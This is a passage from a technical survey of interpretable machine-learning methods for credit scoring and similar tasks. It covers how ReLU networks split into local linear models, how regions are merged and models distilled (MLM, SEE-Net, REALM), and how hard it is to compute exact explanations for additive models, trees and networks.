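The coefficients in such a region are exact for the network but say much less about borrowers. Suppose a region contains one borrower, who has a debt ratio of 40% and two late payments, and the network gives this person log-odds of 0.2. Both of these formulas produce that score:

$$-2 + 0.03\times 40 + 0.5\times 2 = 0.2$$

$$2.4 - 0.03\times 40 - 0.5\times 2 = 0.2$$

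In the first formula, risk rises with debt and late payments, and in the second it falls with both. Both formulas fit the borrower's record equally well. With 35 features there are 36 numbers to determine, so one case barely constrains them. A region with several borrowers who all repaid adds little, since any formula that gives all of them a low score will fit. Nobody can compute an AUC there, because there is no defaulter to rank against the others.

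All regions share the same weights and the score is continuous, so borrowers in other regions influence every formula and the slopes are not arbitrary. But we can't use data inside the region to confirm that the resulting slopes are right.

Six of the ten largest local models for the FICO data ranked borrowers poorly within their own group but well across the whole training set, and their coefficients were similar. The network had apparently cut one nearly linear relationship into thousands of pieces. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of trained networks that also found many regions with almost the same formula as others nearby.

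### Smaller and sparser networks

The simplest remedy is to use fewer hidden units. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with two layers of five units on home loan data. Such a network can have at most 638 regions, and only 62 contained training cases. Fourteen of the 62 (23%) contained only one case or cases with only one outcome. A network this small might miss real patterns, but Sudjianto and colleagues considered its accuracy comparable to the best earlier results on these data.

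A modeller who doesn't want to fix the size in advance can start with a larger network and penalise its weights. An *L1 penalty* adds their absolute values to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}_i + \lambda\sum_{w}|w|$$

The penalty pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so weights that contribute little to the fit become exactly zero. If all of a hidden unit's incoming weights reach zero, the unit gives the same output for everyone and no longer creates a boundary. But one remaining weight is enough for a boundary, so $\lambda$ controls the number of regions only indirectly, and the modeller has to try several values and count the regions each one produces.

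Sudjianto and Zhang reduced a ReLU network to a few linear models using artificial data in which one class of points forms a ring around the other. A suitable penalty left a little over ten linear formulas, not counting constants. Without a penalty, a network with four layers of 40 units had produced 530 formulas for data of the same kind.

*Regularized ReLU Neural Network for Self-explanatory Credit Scoring Model* proposes the L1 penalty for lenders and derives the reasons for a refusal from the resulting formulas. It compares the approach to the older practice of dividing applicants into segments and building a separate scorecard for each. A sparse ReLU network also amounts to a set of segments, each with its own scorecard. However, it defines the segment boundaries using weighted sums of features, while an analyst usually uses a simple rule, such as whether the applicant is already a customer.

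A developer can simplify some hidden units without changing any prediction. If a unit is off for every possible applicant, the developer can delete it, and if it is on for every possible applicant, the developer can replace it with an ordinary linear unit. Neither change affects the number of regions, because a unit that never switches between on and off creates no boundary between regions.

Sudjianto and Zhang also give sparse ReLU networks four stars out of four for local interpretability but only 2.5 for global interpretability. GAMI-Net, the additive model built from small networks, gets 3.5 for both. The ratings draw on eight characteristics, including linearity, sparsity and whether one can plot the effects, but no formula combines these into the overall score. Sudjianto and Zhang worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo and had helped develop both methods. The ratings are their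 own judgement and do not come from tests with readers. It is plausible that sparse ReLU networks rank higher locally and GAMI-Net globally, because a linear formula is the simplest possible account of one applicant, while a set of curves covers all applicants at once.

### Merging similar regions

If a trained network has many nearly identical formulas, a developer can combine them. Sudjianto and colleagues do it as follows:

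1. For each region that contains training cases, average their features to find its centre.
2. Link each region to the regions with the nearest centres. Begin with a number of neighbours equal to 1% of all the local models, and raise it until every region is connected to the rest.
3. Treat each region as a cluster, and keep joining the linked clusters with the most similar coefficients and constants until $K$ clusters remain.
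4. Move any cluster with too few cases, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large one.
5. Fit a new regression to the actual outcomes in each cluster, with a penalty on the coefficients if there are many features.

They choose $K$ by trying values between 1 and 20. If three neighbouring regions have a constant and two coefficients of (−1.0, 0.8, 0.5), (−1.1, 0.9, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.1, 1.2), the first two merge because they are only 0.17 apart, while the third is at least 1.27 from either.

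This distance is a crude measure of similarity. It depends on the units of the features, so they need a common scale. It can also be large for formulas that make similar predictions. If two features are almost identical, a formula with coefficients 0.9 and 0 gives nearly the same predictions as one with 0 and 0.9, but the distance between them is again 1.27.

The new regressions from step 5 describe the borrowers in each cluster but no longer reproduce the network exactly. This does no harm if the lender makes its decisions with the merged model, because the regressions are then the model itself and not an approximate explanation of another one. But the merged model's score, unlike the original network's, is not continuous. It can jump at the boundary between two clusters, so two nearly identical applicants may get noticeably different probabilities.

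The lender must also keep the original network. To score a new applicant, it runs the network, records which units are on, and looks up the cluster for that pattern. If the pattern is new, the method uses the nearest known regions. The applicant gets a short formula, but the reason for that choice of formula still lies in the network.

*Flattening* removes this dependence. It builds a new network with one hidden layer and one unit for each merged formula:

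$$\text{score} = c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \max\left(0,\; \tilde b_k + \tilde w_k \cdot x\right)$$

The starting values of $\tilde w_k$ and $\tilde b_k$ come from the merged formulas, and the initial output weights come from a regression. Further training then adjusts all of these parameters together. The resulting network is small but not always easier to read than the merged model, because several units can be on for the same applicant. Three units can form up to eight on/off patterns, each with its own linear formula, so three merged formulas may become eight.

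### Results over 100 runs

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times on four datasets. They also trained networks with random starting weights and the same size as the flattened networks. The first two rows of the table give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two give AUC.

| Data | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Same size, random start | Average number of clusters |
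|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 0.3351 | 10.28 |
| Boston house prices (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 | 3.95 |
| Artificial rings (AUC) | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 0.8845 | 0.8280 | 9.38 |
| FICO (AUC) | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 0.7962 | 0.7545 | 1.55 |

On the FICO data, merging left only 1.55 clusters on average and raised the AUC by 0.0048, about half the standard deviation between runs. A merged model with one cluster is a logistic regression, so one logistic regression nearly sufficed for data that had produced 7,423 formulas. This fits the outcome of the contest, where readable models did as well as opaque ones. The comparison did not include a logistic regression fitted without a network, which would have shown directly whether the network contributed anything.

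Merging reduced accuracy much more on the artificial data, where the true patterns are curved. It raised the error on the wave by 48% and lowered the AUC on the rings by 0.045. The merged models stayed close to the originals on the Boston house prices but not on these two datasets, although Sudjianto and colleagues describe them as still close on all three.

Flattened networks easily beat randomly started ones of the same size, though the FICO comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The randomly started networks in that comparison had one or two hidden units, and their AUC had a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs. A network with one hidden unit can start with that unit off for every borrower. It then learns nothing and has an AUC of 0.5, and a few such runs would lower the average. Flattening might have lowered the FICO result because even a well-started single unit gives the same score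 to all borrowers for whom it is off.

### Three groups of home loans

The home-loan network with 62 regions is the most detailed example. Its 55 features include the borrower's FICO score, the forecast loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) and the unemployment rate. Sudjianto and colleagues altered the data to protect confidentiality and, because only about 1% of the million original records were defaults, kept equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. Sudjianto and Zhang, who present the same case, report a balanced sample of 16,000.

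Merging reduced the 62 regions to three, which correspond to borrowers of middle, low and high credit quality:

| Credit quality | Training cases | Share that defaulted | AUC within the group | AUC on all training cases | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 | FICO score, loan-to-value ratio |
| Low | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 | Whether the borrower is behind on payments |
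| High | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 | Whether the loan predates the financial crisis |

The low-quality group combines low FICO scores with high loan-to-value ratios, and the high-quality group has the opposite. A longer prediction horizon lowers the predicted risk for low-quality borrowers and raises it for high-quality ones, which Sudjianto and colleagues consider consistent with credit theory.

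The default rates are inflated because the sample was artificially balanced. If 1% of loans default in reality, balancing multiplies the odds of default by 99, which adds about 4.6 to every log-odds score. The corrected default rates would be about 9% in the low-quality group and 0.2% in the high-quality group. A lender that used the uncorrected probabilities would refuse far too many people.

Sudjianto and colleagues report that merging raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388, and that a flattened network with three units reached 0.8368. But elsewhere in the paper they give the original network's test AUC as 0.8429. If that figure is right, merging lowered the AUC by 0.004 instead of raising it by 0.007. Sudjianto and Zhang repeat both figures without explaining the difference. Any loss is small, so the case is better evidence that three formulas can replace 62 than that they predict better.

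One formula might have been enough here too. Applied to all training cases, the formula for middle-quality borrowers has an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.8532 for the three formulas together. Dividing borrowers into groups therefore did not improve the ranking on the training data, though it may have improved the probabilities within each group. The formula for high-quality borrowers may also be unreliable. Its AUC of 0.987 on the cases used to fit it is probably due in large part to chance, because the group contains only about 32 defaults and the formula can use 55 features.

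### Why p-values after merging are too optimistic

Merged groups are large enough for ordinary statistics, and Sudjianto and colleagues propose reporting a p-value and a confidence interval for each coefficient. For a yes-or-no outcome, they use the standard test for logistic regression:

$$z_j = \frac{\hat\beta_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}}, \qquad \Sigma = (X^\top W X)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ holds the features of the group's training cases, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability for case $i$. The test assumes that the groups were defined without using the outcomes. But this procedure trains the network on the outcomes, takes the regions from the network, and merges regions with similar slopes. It then uses the same outcomes to test whether those slopes differ from zero.

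As an extreme example, suppose late payments have no effect on default in any of 20 equally large regions. Separate estimates of the effect would still be slightly positive in about ten regions and slightly negative in the rest. An algorithm that groups regions by slope would put the positive ones together. If each estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$, the ten positive estimates will average about $0.8\sigma$, while the usual formula gives that average a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32\sigma$. The test statistic is therefore about 2.5, for a p-value of about 0.01. The lender would wrongly conclude that late payments raise risk in one group and lower it in the other.

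Real merging should be less misleading than this, because it joins only nearby regions and compares the network's coefficients, which depend on the whole dataset. But the error is in the same direction, and the output doesn't show its size. A lender can avoid it by training the network and forming the groups on one half of the borrowers, then fitting and testing the regressions on the other half. This leaves little data for small groups, since half of the high-quality home loans would contain about 16 defaults.

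The home-loan data record the same loan at several dates, as Sudjianto and Zhang explain, but the standard test treats each record as independent, which usually makes the standard errors too small. The home-loan regressions also used a penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and invalidates the formula above. For penalised models, Sudjianto and colleagues instead refit the coefficients on 100 resampled versions of the data. To capture the uncertainty in the groups as well, they would have to retrain the network for each refit.

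### Using a deep network as a guide

The statistician Jia Li and co-authors have used a deep network as a guide for building a separate *mixture of linear models*, rather than merging the network's own formulas. In this mixture, each case belongs mainly to one group, and each group has its own linear formula.

*Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Lin and Li, 2021) presented the first version, MLM. It clusters the outputs of each hidden layer and puts cases that share a cluster in every layer into the same *cell*. Most cells have too few cases for a regression, so MLM adds 100 artificial cases near the centre of each cell and labels them with the network's predictions. It then merges cells into groups when their regression formulas make similar predictions for the cases in both. Unlike a comparison of coefficients, this comparison doesn't depend on the features'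 units or on how an effect is divided between correlated features. Finally, MLM describes where each group lies in terms of the original features, so the lender can assign a new applicant to a group without the deep network.

On hourly bike rentals, this produced 1,712 cells, which merged into 150 groups. The resulting model had an RMSE of 66.7 rentals, compared with 47.6 for the guiding network and 140.3 for a single linear formula. Few people would read 150 formulas. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that in very small groups, MLM behaves much like copying the nearest known case.

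A model with few groups can still be hard to read. MLM used only three groups to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and its AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.833 for the guiding network. But the formula for the largest group had 700 non-zero coefficients.

The second version, SEE-Net, assigns cases to groups more simply. In *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (Seo and Li, 2024), a deep network generates the groups during training, and a logistic regression learns to reproduce them from the features. The final model consists of that regression and one linear formula per group, and none of the paper's experiments used more than six groups. A person could therefore follow both steps of a prediction.

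Seo and Li's medical results are weaker than their claim that SEE-Net consistently beats logistic regression by a notable margin. SEE-Net's AUC was 0.761 against 0.739 for logistic regression in predicting survival with skin cancer, and 0.778 against 0.765 for Parkinson's disease. Neither difference was statistically significant in their own tests (p = 0.34 and 0.43).

### REALM

The newest version, *REALM*, from September 2026, returns to activation patterns. It starts with a deep network, the *teacher*, and has three stages.

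In the first stage, a *student* network with one wide hidden layer learns to imitate the teacher, a technique known as distillation. For a numerical outcome $y$, training minimises

$$0.7\,\big(f_S(x) - f_T(x)\big)^2 + 0.3\,\big(f_S(x) - y\big)^2$$

averaged over the cases, where $f_S$ is the student and $f_T$ the teacher. The student generally has far fewer regions than the teacher, but 256 units and eight features still allow more than 400 trillion, so the regions need grouping.

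The second stage groups the student's activation patterns, which are lists of ones and zeros. Each group $k$ has a central pattern $\mu_k$, and the distance of a case with pattern $s$ from that centre is

$$D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[1 + (\omega-1)s_j\big]\,(s_j - \mu_{kj})^2$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden units. The weight $\omega$, which is 2 or 10 in the experiments on tables, makes a mismatch count for more when the case's unit is on. Each case gets a weight for each group, and the nearest group gets nearly all of it. Cases in the same activation region always have the same weights. MLM and SEE-Net can separate such cases because they group the numerical outputs of the units.

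The third stage fits a linear model, called an *expert*, to each group, and the prediction is a weighted average of the experts' outputs. Groups with too few cases get artificial ones labelled by the teacher. For California house prices, the 13,209 training cases were split into 150 groups, about 88 per group on average, and any group with fewer than 100 was topped up to that number. Many of the experts were therefore fitted partly to the teacher's predictions as well as to actual house prices.

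A separate logistic regression, the *explanatory gate*, predicts a case's group from its features. Someone can read the gate to see why a case belongs to a group, and the group's expert to see what determines the prediction. In the standard version of REALM, however, the student assigns cases to groups and the gate only explains those assignments post hoc, so Rudin's objection applies to it. The gate reproduced the groups almost perfectly for bike rentals, with an AUC of 0.988, but its AUC was only 0.738 for California house prices, where its explanation of an assignment would often be wrong.

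The REALM-EG variant solves this by using the gate to assign the cases and then refitting the experts. Across six datasets, three of them image datasets, this made the results at most 1.6% worse, and it slightly improved them on bike rentals and house prices. For a decision about a person, REALM-EG seems clearly preferable, because the gate's choice of expert and that expert's linear model are the actual calculation behind the prediction.

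### How many groups?

More groups allow a closer fit, but they leave fewer cases for each expert and make assignments less stable. *REALM* quantifies the second cost for an idealised model in which the true groups are known and linear scores determine them. If random noise disturbs a case's features, the probability that the case changes group is at most

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma B} - \sqrt{2\log(K-1)}\right)_+^2\right)$$

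where $m$ is the lead of the case's own group over the runner-up, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, $B$ a limit on the size of the scoring weights, and $K$ the number of groups. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. With $m/(2\sigma B) = 4$, the limit is 7% for five groups, 48% for 50 and 70% for 150. These are upper limits, so the actual probabilities may be far lower, but the guarantee for an individual applicant weakens as groups multiply.

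The best number of groups depended on the data. The error for bike rentals was lowest with ten groups, at 134.7, and rose with more. For house prices and for a dataset of forest types, accuracy kept improving up to 200 groups, the largest number tested. The main experiments used 50 groups for bikes, 150 for houses and 30 for forests.

The models are hard to read as a whole because they have many experts, and each expert keeps nearly all the features despite an L1 penalty that could have removed some. The house-price model has 150 experts, each with eight coefficients and a constant, for a total of 1,350 numbers. The effect of a home's age is positive in some groups and negative in others, so it is hard to summarise. An individual prediction is still easy to follow because it usually depends on one expert.

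### Accuracy against other models

*REALM* compares the method with opaque and readable models on the three tables. The first two columns give RMSE and the last gives AUC.

| Model | Bike rentals (RMSE) | California housing (RMSE) | Forest types (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |
| Teacher network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
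| LASSO | 203.5 | 0.830 | – |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 0.937 |
| GAM | 241.1 | 1.050 | 0.943 |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| MLM, merged | 823.2 | 0.682 | – |

The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from replacing the student with groups and linear formulas. This replacement raises the error by 57% on bike rentals and 16% on house prices. None of the three tables concerns loans, patients or defendants, and none has a yes-or-no outcome.

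The researchers call REALM the strongest interpretable model on all three, but the models it was compared with look weak. LASSO is a linear regression with an L1 penalty, and a GAM can reproduce any linear formula by making its curves straight. A GAM with well-chosen smoothing should therefore rarely do much worse than LASSO. Here the GAM's error was 18% higher than LASSO's on bike rentals and 26% higher on house prices, which suggests poor tuning or a fault in the fitting. MLM's error on bike rentals was also about twelve times what its developers had reported, which the researchers attribute to instability under their experimental setup.

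Seo and colleagues had found that, as expected, a GAM beat linear regression on the same two datasets. Its error was 101.1 against 140.3 on bike rentals, and 0.640 against 0.727 on house prices. The two studies split and prepared the data differently, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Taken at face value, they suggest that an ordinary GAM without pairs would clearly beat REALM on bike rentals and lose to it by about 5% on house prices. The EBM with pairs in Koike's comparison would beat REALM on both.

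## Which questions about a prediction can be answered exactly

An additive model's curves or a ReLU network's formulas describe the whole model, but some questions about it still take a lot of computing to answer. A rejected applicant may ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval, and an exact answer requires a search through combinations of feature values. For some models this search is quick, but for others nobody knows a method that is always quick. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes an approach based on this difference, which defines a model as interpretable if a computer can work out explanations of it efficiently.

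### Sufficient features, smallest changes and shares

Let $f(x)$ be the lender's decision for an applicant with features $x$. For a set of features $S$, write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an application with this applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the values $z$ for all the others. An applicant or auditor might ask about:

- *Sufficient features.* Which features settle the decision on their own? A set $S$ is sufficient if $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every possible $z$. Small sets are the most informative.
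- *The smallest change.* How few features would have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is the smallest $S$ for which some $z$ gives $f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$.
- *The share of outcomes.* If the features in $S$ stay fixed, what fraction of all possible values of the others leads to the same decision?

These definitions cover every combination of values, including ones that no real applicant has, such as several late payments and no accounts. A single impossible combination can stop a set of features from being sufficient. The share gives every combination equal weight, so it can differ from the share of real applicants who get the same decision. A lender can estimate the share among real applicants by counting cases in its own records.

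### Why additive models make the search easy

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds of default are zero or higher. An additive model with three features and an intercept of zero gives one applicant these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Most it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Debt ratio | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
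| Account age | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The score is 1.6, so the lender refuses the loan. If late payments stay as they are and the other two features take their most favourable values, the score is still 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.6. Late payments alone are therefore enough for refusal. Debt ratio and account age together are not enough, because the best possible late-payment record would bring the score down to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.4.

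The last column also gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Late payments can lower the score by 2.0, which is more than 1.6, so changing them alone can reverse it. Their contribution would have to fall from 1.2 to below −0.4, so a slightly better record would not be enough.

This works because the lowest value of a sum of separate curves is the sum of their lowest values:

$$\min_z \sum_j f_j(z_j) = \sum_j \min_{z_j} f_j(z_j)$$

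In an additive model, the value of one feature that lowers the score most never depends on the other features, so a program can search each feature's curve separately. It then sorts the features by how much each can lower the score and fixes them in that order until the score can no longer fall below zero. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that this procedure always finds a smallest sufficient set.

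This order can differ from a ranking by contribution. If the debt-ratio curve never fell below +0.4, changing the debt ratio could lower this applicant's score by at most 0.1. The debt ratio would then rank last, although it contributes more to the refusal than account age does. A list of sufficient features therefore cannot replace the principal reasons in a refusal notice.

A general ReLU network doesn't allow separate searches. Take two features between 0 and 1 and a network with one hidden unit:

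$$\text{score} = 0.5 - \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At (0, 0) the score is 0.5. Raising either feature alone to 1 leaves the score unchanged, so someone testing one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. But raising both to 1 lowers the score to −0.5 and reverses the decision. With many features and hidden units, a program may have to check a huge number of such combinations.

### How hard each question is

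Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are for models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Their results use five standard classes of problem:

- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
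- *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as a specific change that reverses a decision.
- *coNP* contains those for which it can quickly check the evidence for a "no", such as one application that shows a set of features is not sufficient.
- $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step.
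- *#P* contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. If a polynomial-time algorithm solved a complete problem for any of the last four classes, P would equal NP. Most researchers doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has disproved it.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
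|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Share of outcomes | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

ReLU networks are hard to analyze exactly because their units can act as logic gates. With inputs of 0 and 1, $\max(0, 1-x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and checking whether some input changes its output can amount to checking whether the formula can ever be true, which is the NP-complete problem of Boolean satisfiability.

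The table supports the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but it doesn't rank linear models against trees, because finding a smallest sufficient set is easier for a linear model and calculating a share is easier for a tree. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of questions, and they don't present it as the definitive meaning of interpretability.

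Calculating shares is in the same complexity class for linear models and ReLU networks, but it is easier in practice for linear models. For a linear model, it means counting the combinations of weights whose total passes a threshold. A program can do this quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points-based scorecard. With arbitrary weights, it can still quickly approximate the answer to any chosen accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no program can quickly compute even a good approximation for every ReLU network.

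All these results concern the worst case as models grow. A computer can still try every input to a small model, such as the 1,024 possible inputs to a model with ten yes-or-no features. The complexity classes also don't separate shallow from deep networks, since a few layers are enough to make the questions hard. Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification to show that finding the smallest change is easier with 6 layers than with 36. That result depends on a further unproved assumption and has little bearing on the networks in this field, which usually have one to four hidden layers.

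### When additive models are hard to explain

The easy search for additive models depends on finding the lowest point of each curve. Bassan and colleagues showed in October 2025 that this can itself be hard, depending on the kind of curve and the values that a feature can take:

| Feature values | Curves | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest change | SHAP for the score | SHAP or share for the yes-or-no decision |
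|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Any | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| A wide range of whole numbers, or continuous | Splines | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| A wide range of whole numbers, or continuous | Neural networks or boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If there are only a few possible values, a program can try each one. For a cubic spline, it can check the ends and turning points of each piece. A deep neural network with one input can have a very large number of bends, and no known method always finds its lowest point quickly.

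The result for boosted trees should not apply to ordinary EBMs, because an EBM's curve is a lookup table and a program can find its lowest value by checking every bin. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing features into bins to make hard questions easy.

Regression and classification differ only for SHAP. For an additive score, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution, provided the calculation treats the features as independent. If the curves average zero over the reference population, the SHAP value of late payments in the example is 1.2. A yes-or-no decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold, so the effect of one feature depends on how close the others bring the score to that threshold. A lender can avoid the hard problem of computing SHAP values for the decision by applying SHAP to the log-odds.

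Rounding also helps. Suppose a lender rounds all bin heights to 0.01 and every total lies between −10 and 10. A program can process the features one at a time, counting how many combinations reach each of the 2,001 possible totals. With 20 features of 1,024 bins each, that takes about 41 million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. The share computed from these counts is exact for the rounded model, so it describes the lender's decisions exactly only if the lender uses the rounded heights to make them.

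An auditor may instead ask whether a feature such as race can ever change a decision. This is easy to answer if all the features are continuous and the curves are splines, because any feature whose curve is not flat can then change the decision for some possible applicant, as long as the model accepts some applicants and refuses others. If the features are discrete, a feature with a small effect might never change a decision, because no combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the cut-off. Checking this is coNP-complete for every kind of additive model in the study, even when each feature has only a few possible values.

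These theorems cover models without pair functions, and Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to later work. This is a serious gap because EBMs include pairs by default. A program can handle one isolated pair by treating it as a single feature with a two-way table. But if late payments are paired with both the debt ratio and account age, the program has to search all three features together.

### Guaranteed explanations for neural additive models

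For neural curves, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a *verifier*, a program that can prove a statement about a neural network for a whole range of inputs. Their method, from February 2026, has two stages:

1. For each feature, start with an upper and a lower limit on the curve's lowest value. Ask the verifier whether the curve stays above the midpoint, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat until the order of the features is certain.
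2. Sort the features by how much each can lower the score, and use a binary search to find how many of the top ones must stay fixed.

In the loan example, the first stage could stop once it had shown that late payments can lower the score by 1.8 to 2.2, the debt ratio by 0.6 to 0.8, and account age by 0.2 to 0.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the order is certain even without exact values. With 20 features, the second stage needs about five checks of the full model, even though there are about a million possible sets of features.

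The guarantee applies only to values within a chosen distance of the applicant's own. A set that is sufficient for moderate changes may not be sufficient for large ones, so a lender that reports such an explanation should also state the distance.

Existing methods solve an easier problem. They remove features one at a time until they can't remove another, which doesn't always give the smallest set. Suppose three features can lower a score of 1.2 by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Fixing the first is enough. Fixing the other two is also enough, and neither of them can be dropped, so a method that removes the first feature early ends with two features instead of one. The table compares the new method with two versions of this approach, which try to remove features in different orders.

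| Data | New method | Removal in listed order | Removal in order of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method's explanations were much shorter in most comparisons. Bassan and colleagues also describe it as substantially faster, but on the FICO data it was slower than both alternatives and took over five minutes per applicant. The same question could be answered almost instantly for a spline model or an EBM without pairwise interactions.

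Checking 1,000 evenly spaced test points instead of using the verifier took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting explanations on the CREDIT data and 25% on the FICO data. Test points can miss a narrow dip in a curve.

For typical neural additive models, though, there may be a simpler exact method. The curve of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight segments, so its lowest point is at the end of a segment. A network with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, one of the designs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, has at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 segments, few enough that a computer could list them all. The worst case in the paper's hardness proof needs a much deeper network, with three layers for every binary digit of the input.

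### Solving a small ReLU network exactly

An ordinary ReLU network has no separate curves to search, but it is linear across all inputs that share an activation pattern. A computer can therefore quickly check whether any input with a given pattern reverses the decision. Checking every pattern is difficult because there are so many. Unwrapping checks only the regions that contain past borrowers, but a guarantee has to cover the other regions too.

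*Mixed-integer solvers* are programs that find values satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU network to one, a developer gives each hidden unit a variable $\delta$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If $s$ is the unit's weighted sum, $h$ its output and $M$ a number larger than $|s|$ can ever be, the conditions are

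$$s = h - r, \qquad 0 \le h \le M\delta, \qquad 0 \le r \le M(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

When $\delta = 1$, the extra variable $r$ must be zero, so the output $h$ equals $s$. When $\delta = 0$, the output must be zero and $s$ can't be positive. The developer then fixes some features at the applicant's values and asks the solver for an input with a different decision. If the solver proves that none exists, the fixed features are sufficient for the decision. Twenty-four hidden units have up to 16.8 million on/off patterns, but the solver can often rule out large groups of them at once, for example when the settings of a few units make a reversal impossible.

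Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use such a solver to produce a change together with the conditions under which it is guaranteed to work. Their procedure is:

1. Allow every feature to change.
2. Fix one feature at the applicant's value and ask whether changes to the others can still reverse the decision. If they can, leave it fixed; if not, release it. Do this for every feature.
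3. The features that remain free are the ones to change, and the solver supplies their new values.
4. Starting from the changed application, release the unchanged features one at a time, and keep fixed only those that the new decision depends on.

The result might be a statement such as "With no late payments and the same debt ratio, you would be approved at any account age." An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives one changed application that would succeed, but doesn't show which of the other details have to stay the same.

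Ignatiev and colleagues ran the procedure on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, each with 7 to 60 features. Each network had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and between 273 and 1,121 parameters. The solver finished every case on a laptop. An explanation took 0.31 seconds on average (median 0.076, maximum 27.7) and required about 53 queries to the solver. Several of the datasets are medical, but none concerns lending or criminal justice.

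These times apply to networks with 24 hidden units. The FICO network that unwrapped into thousands of formulas had 160, and the study doesn't show how long a solver would need for one that large. The answers are also exact only up to numerical tolerances. The solver ignored any reversal in which the new class led by less than 0.0001.

The suggested changes involved few features, with a median of one and a mean of 2.1. They are not always the smallest possible, because the procedure stops when it can't remove another feature. On the promoters dataset, the formal method changed 6.1 features on average, while DiCE, a popular tool that searches for a single changed case, changed 4.2. But across all datasets, the formal method changed no more features than DiCE in 80% of cases.

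The guarantees were narrow even though the changes were short. On average, about 21 other features had to keep their values, and only 17% of features were free to vary. In 22% of cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the changed application itself. About a third of the changed cases lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. Using the solver to move them further from it raised the share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of single-case guarantees to 12%.

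The study treated every column as a number that could take any value in its range. For a loan applicant, this could produce advice to have 1.4 late payments or to become younger. A lender can add rules that exclude such changes, but it must then decide which changes are realistic.

Ignatiev and colleagues also explained boosted ensembles of 50 small trees per class, using a different kind of solver. All 3,755 explanations finished again, in 2.1 seconds on average, and 58% of the features were free to vary. This share was higher than for the ReLU networks partly because the ensembles ignored some features altogether, but even among the features they used, 49% were free. Exact answers to single questions are therefore possible for some opaque models too, although each answer covers only a small part of what the model does. Listing every alternative takes much more computation. In a search for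 every smallest change to the ensembles' inputs, 428 of the 3,755 runs were unfinished after five minutes, and one completed run produced 17,697 alternatives.

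## Whether people can use what these models show

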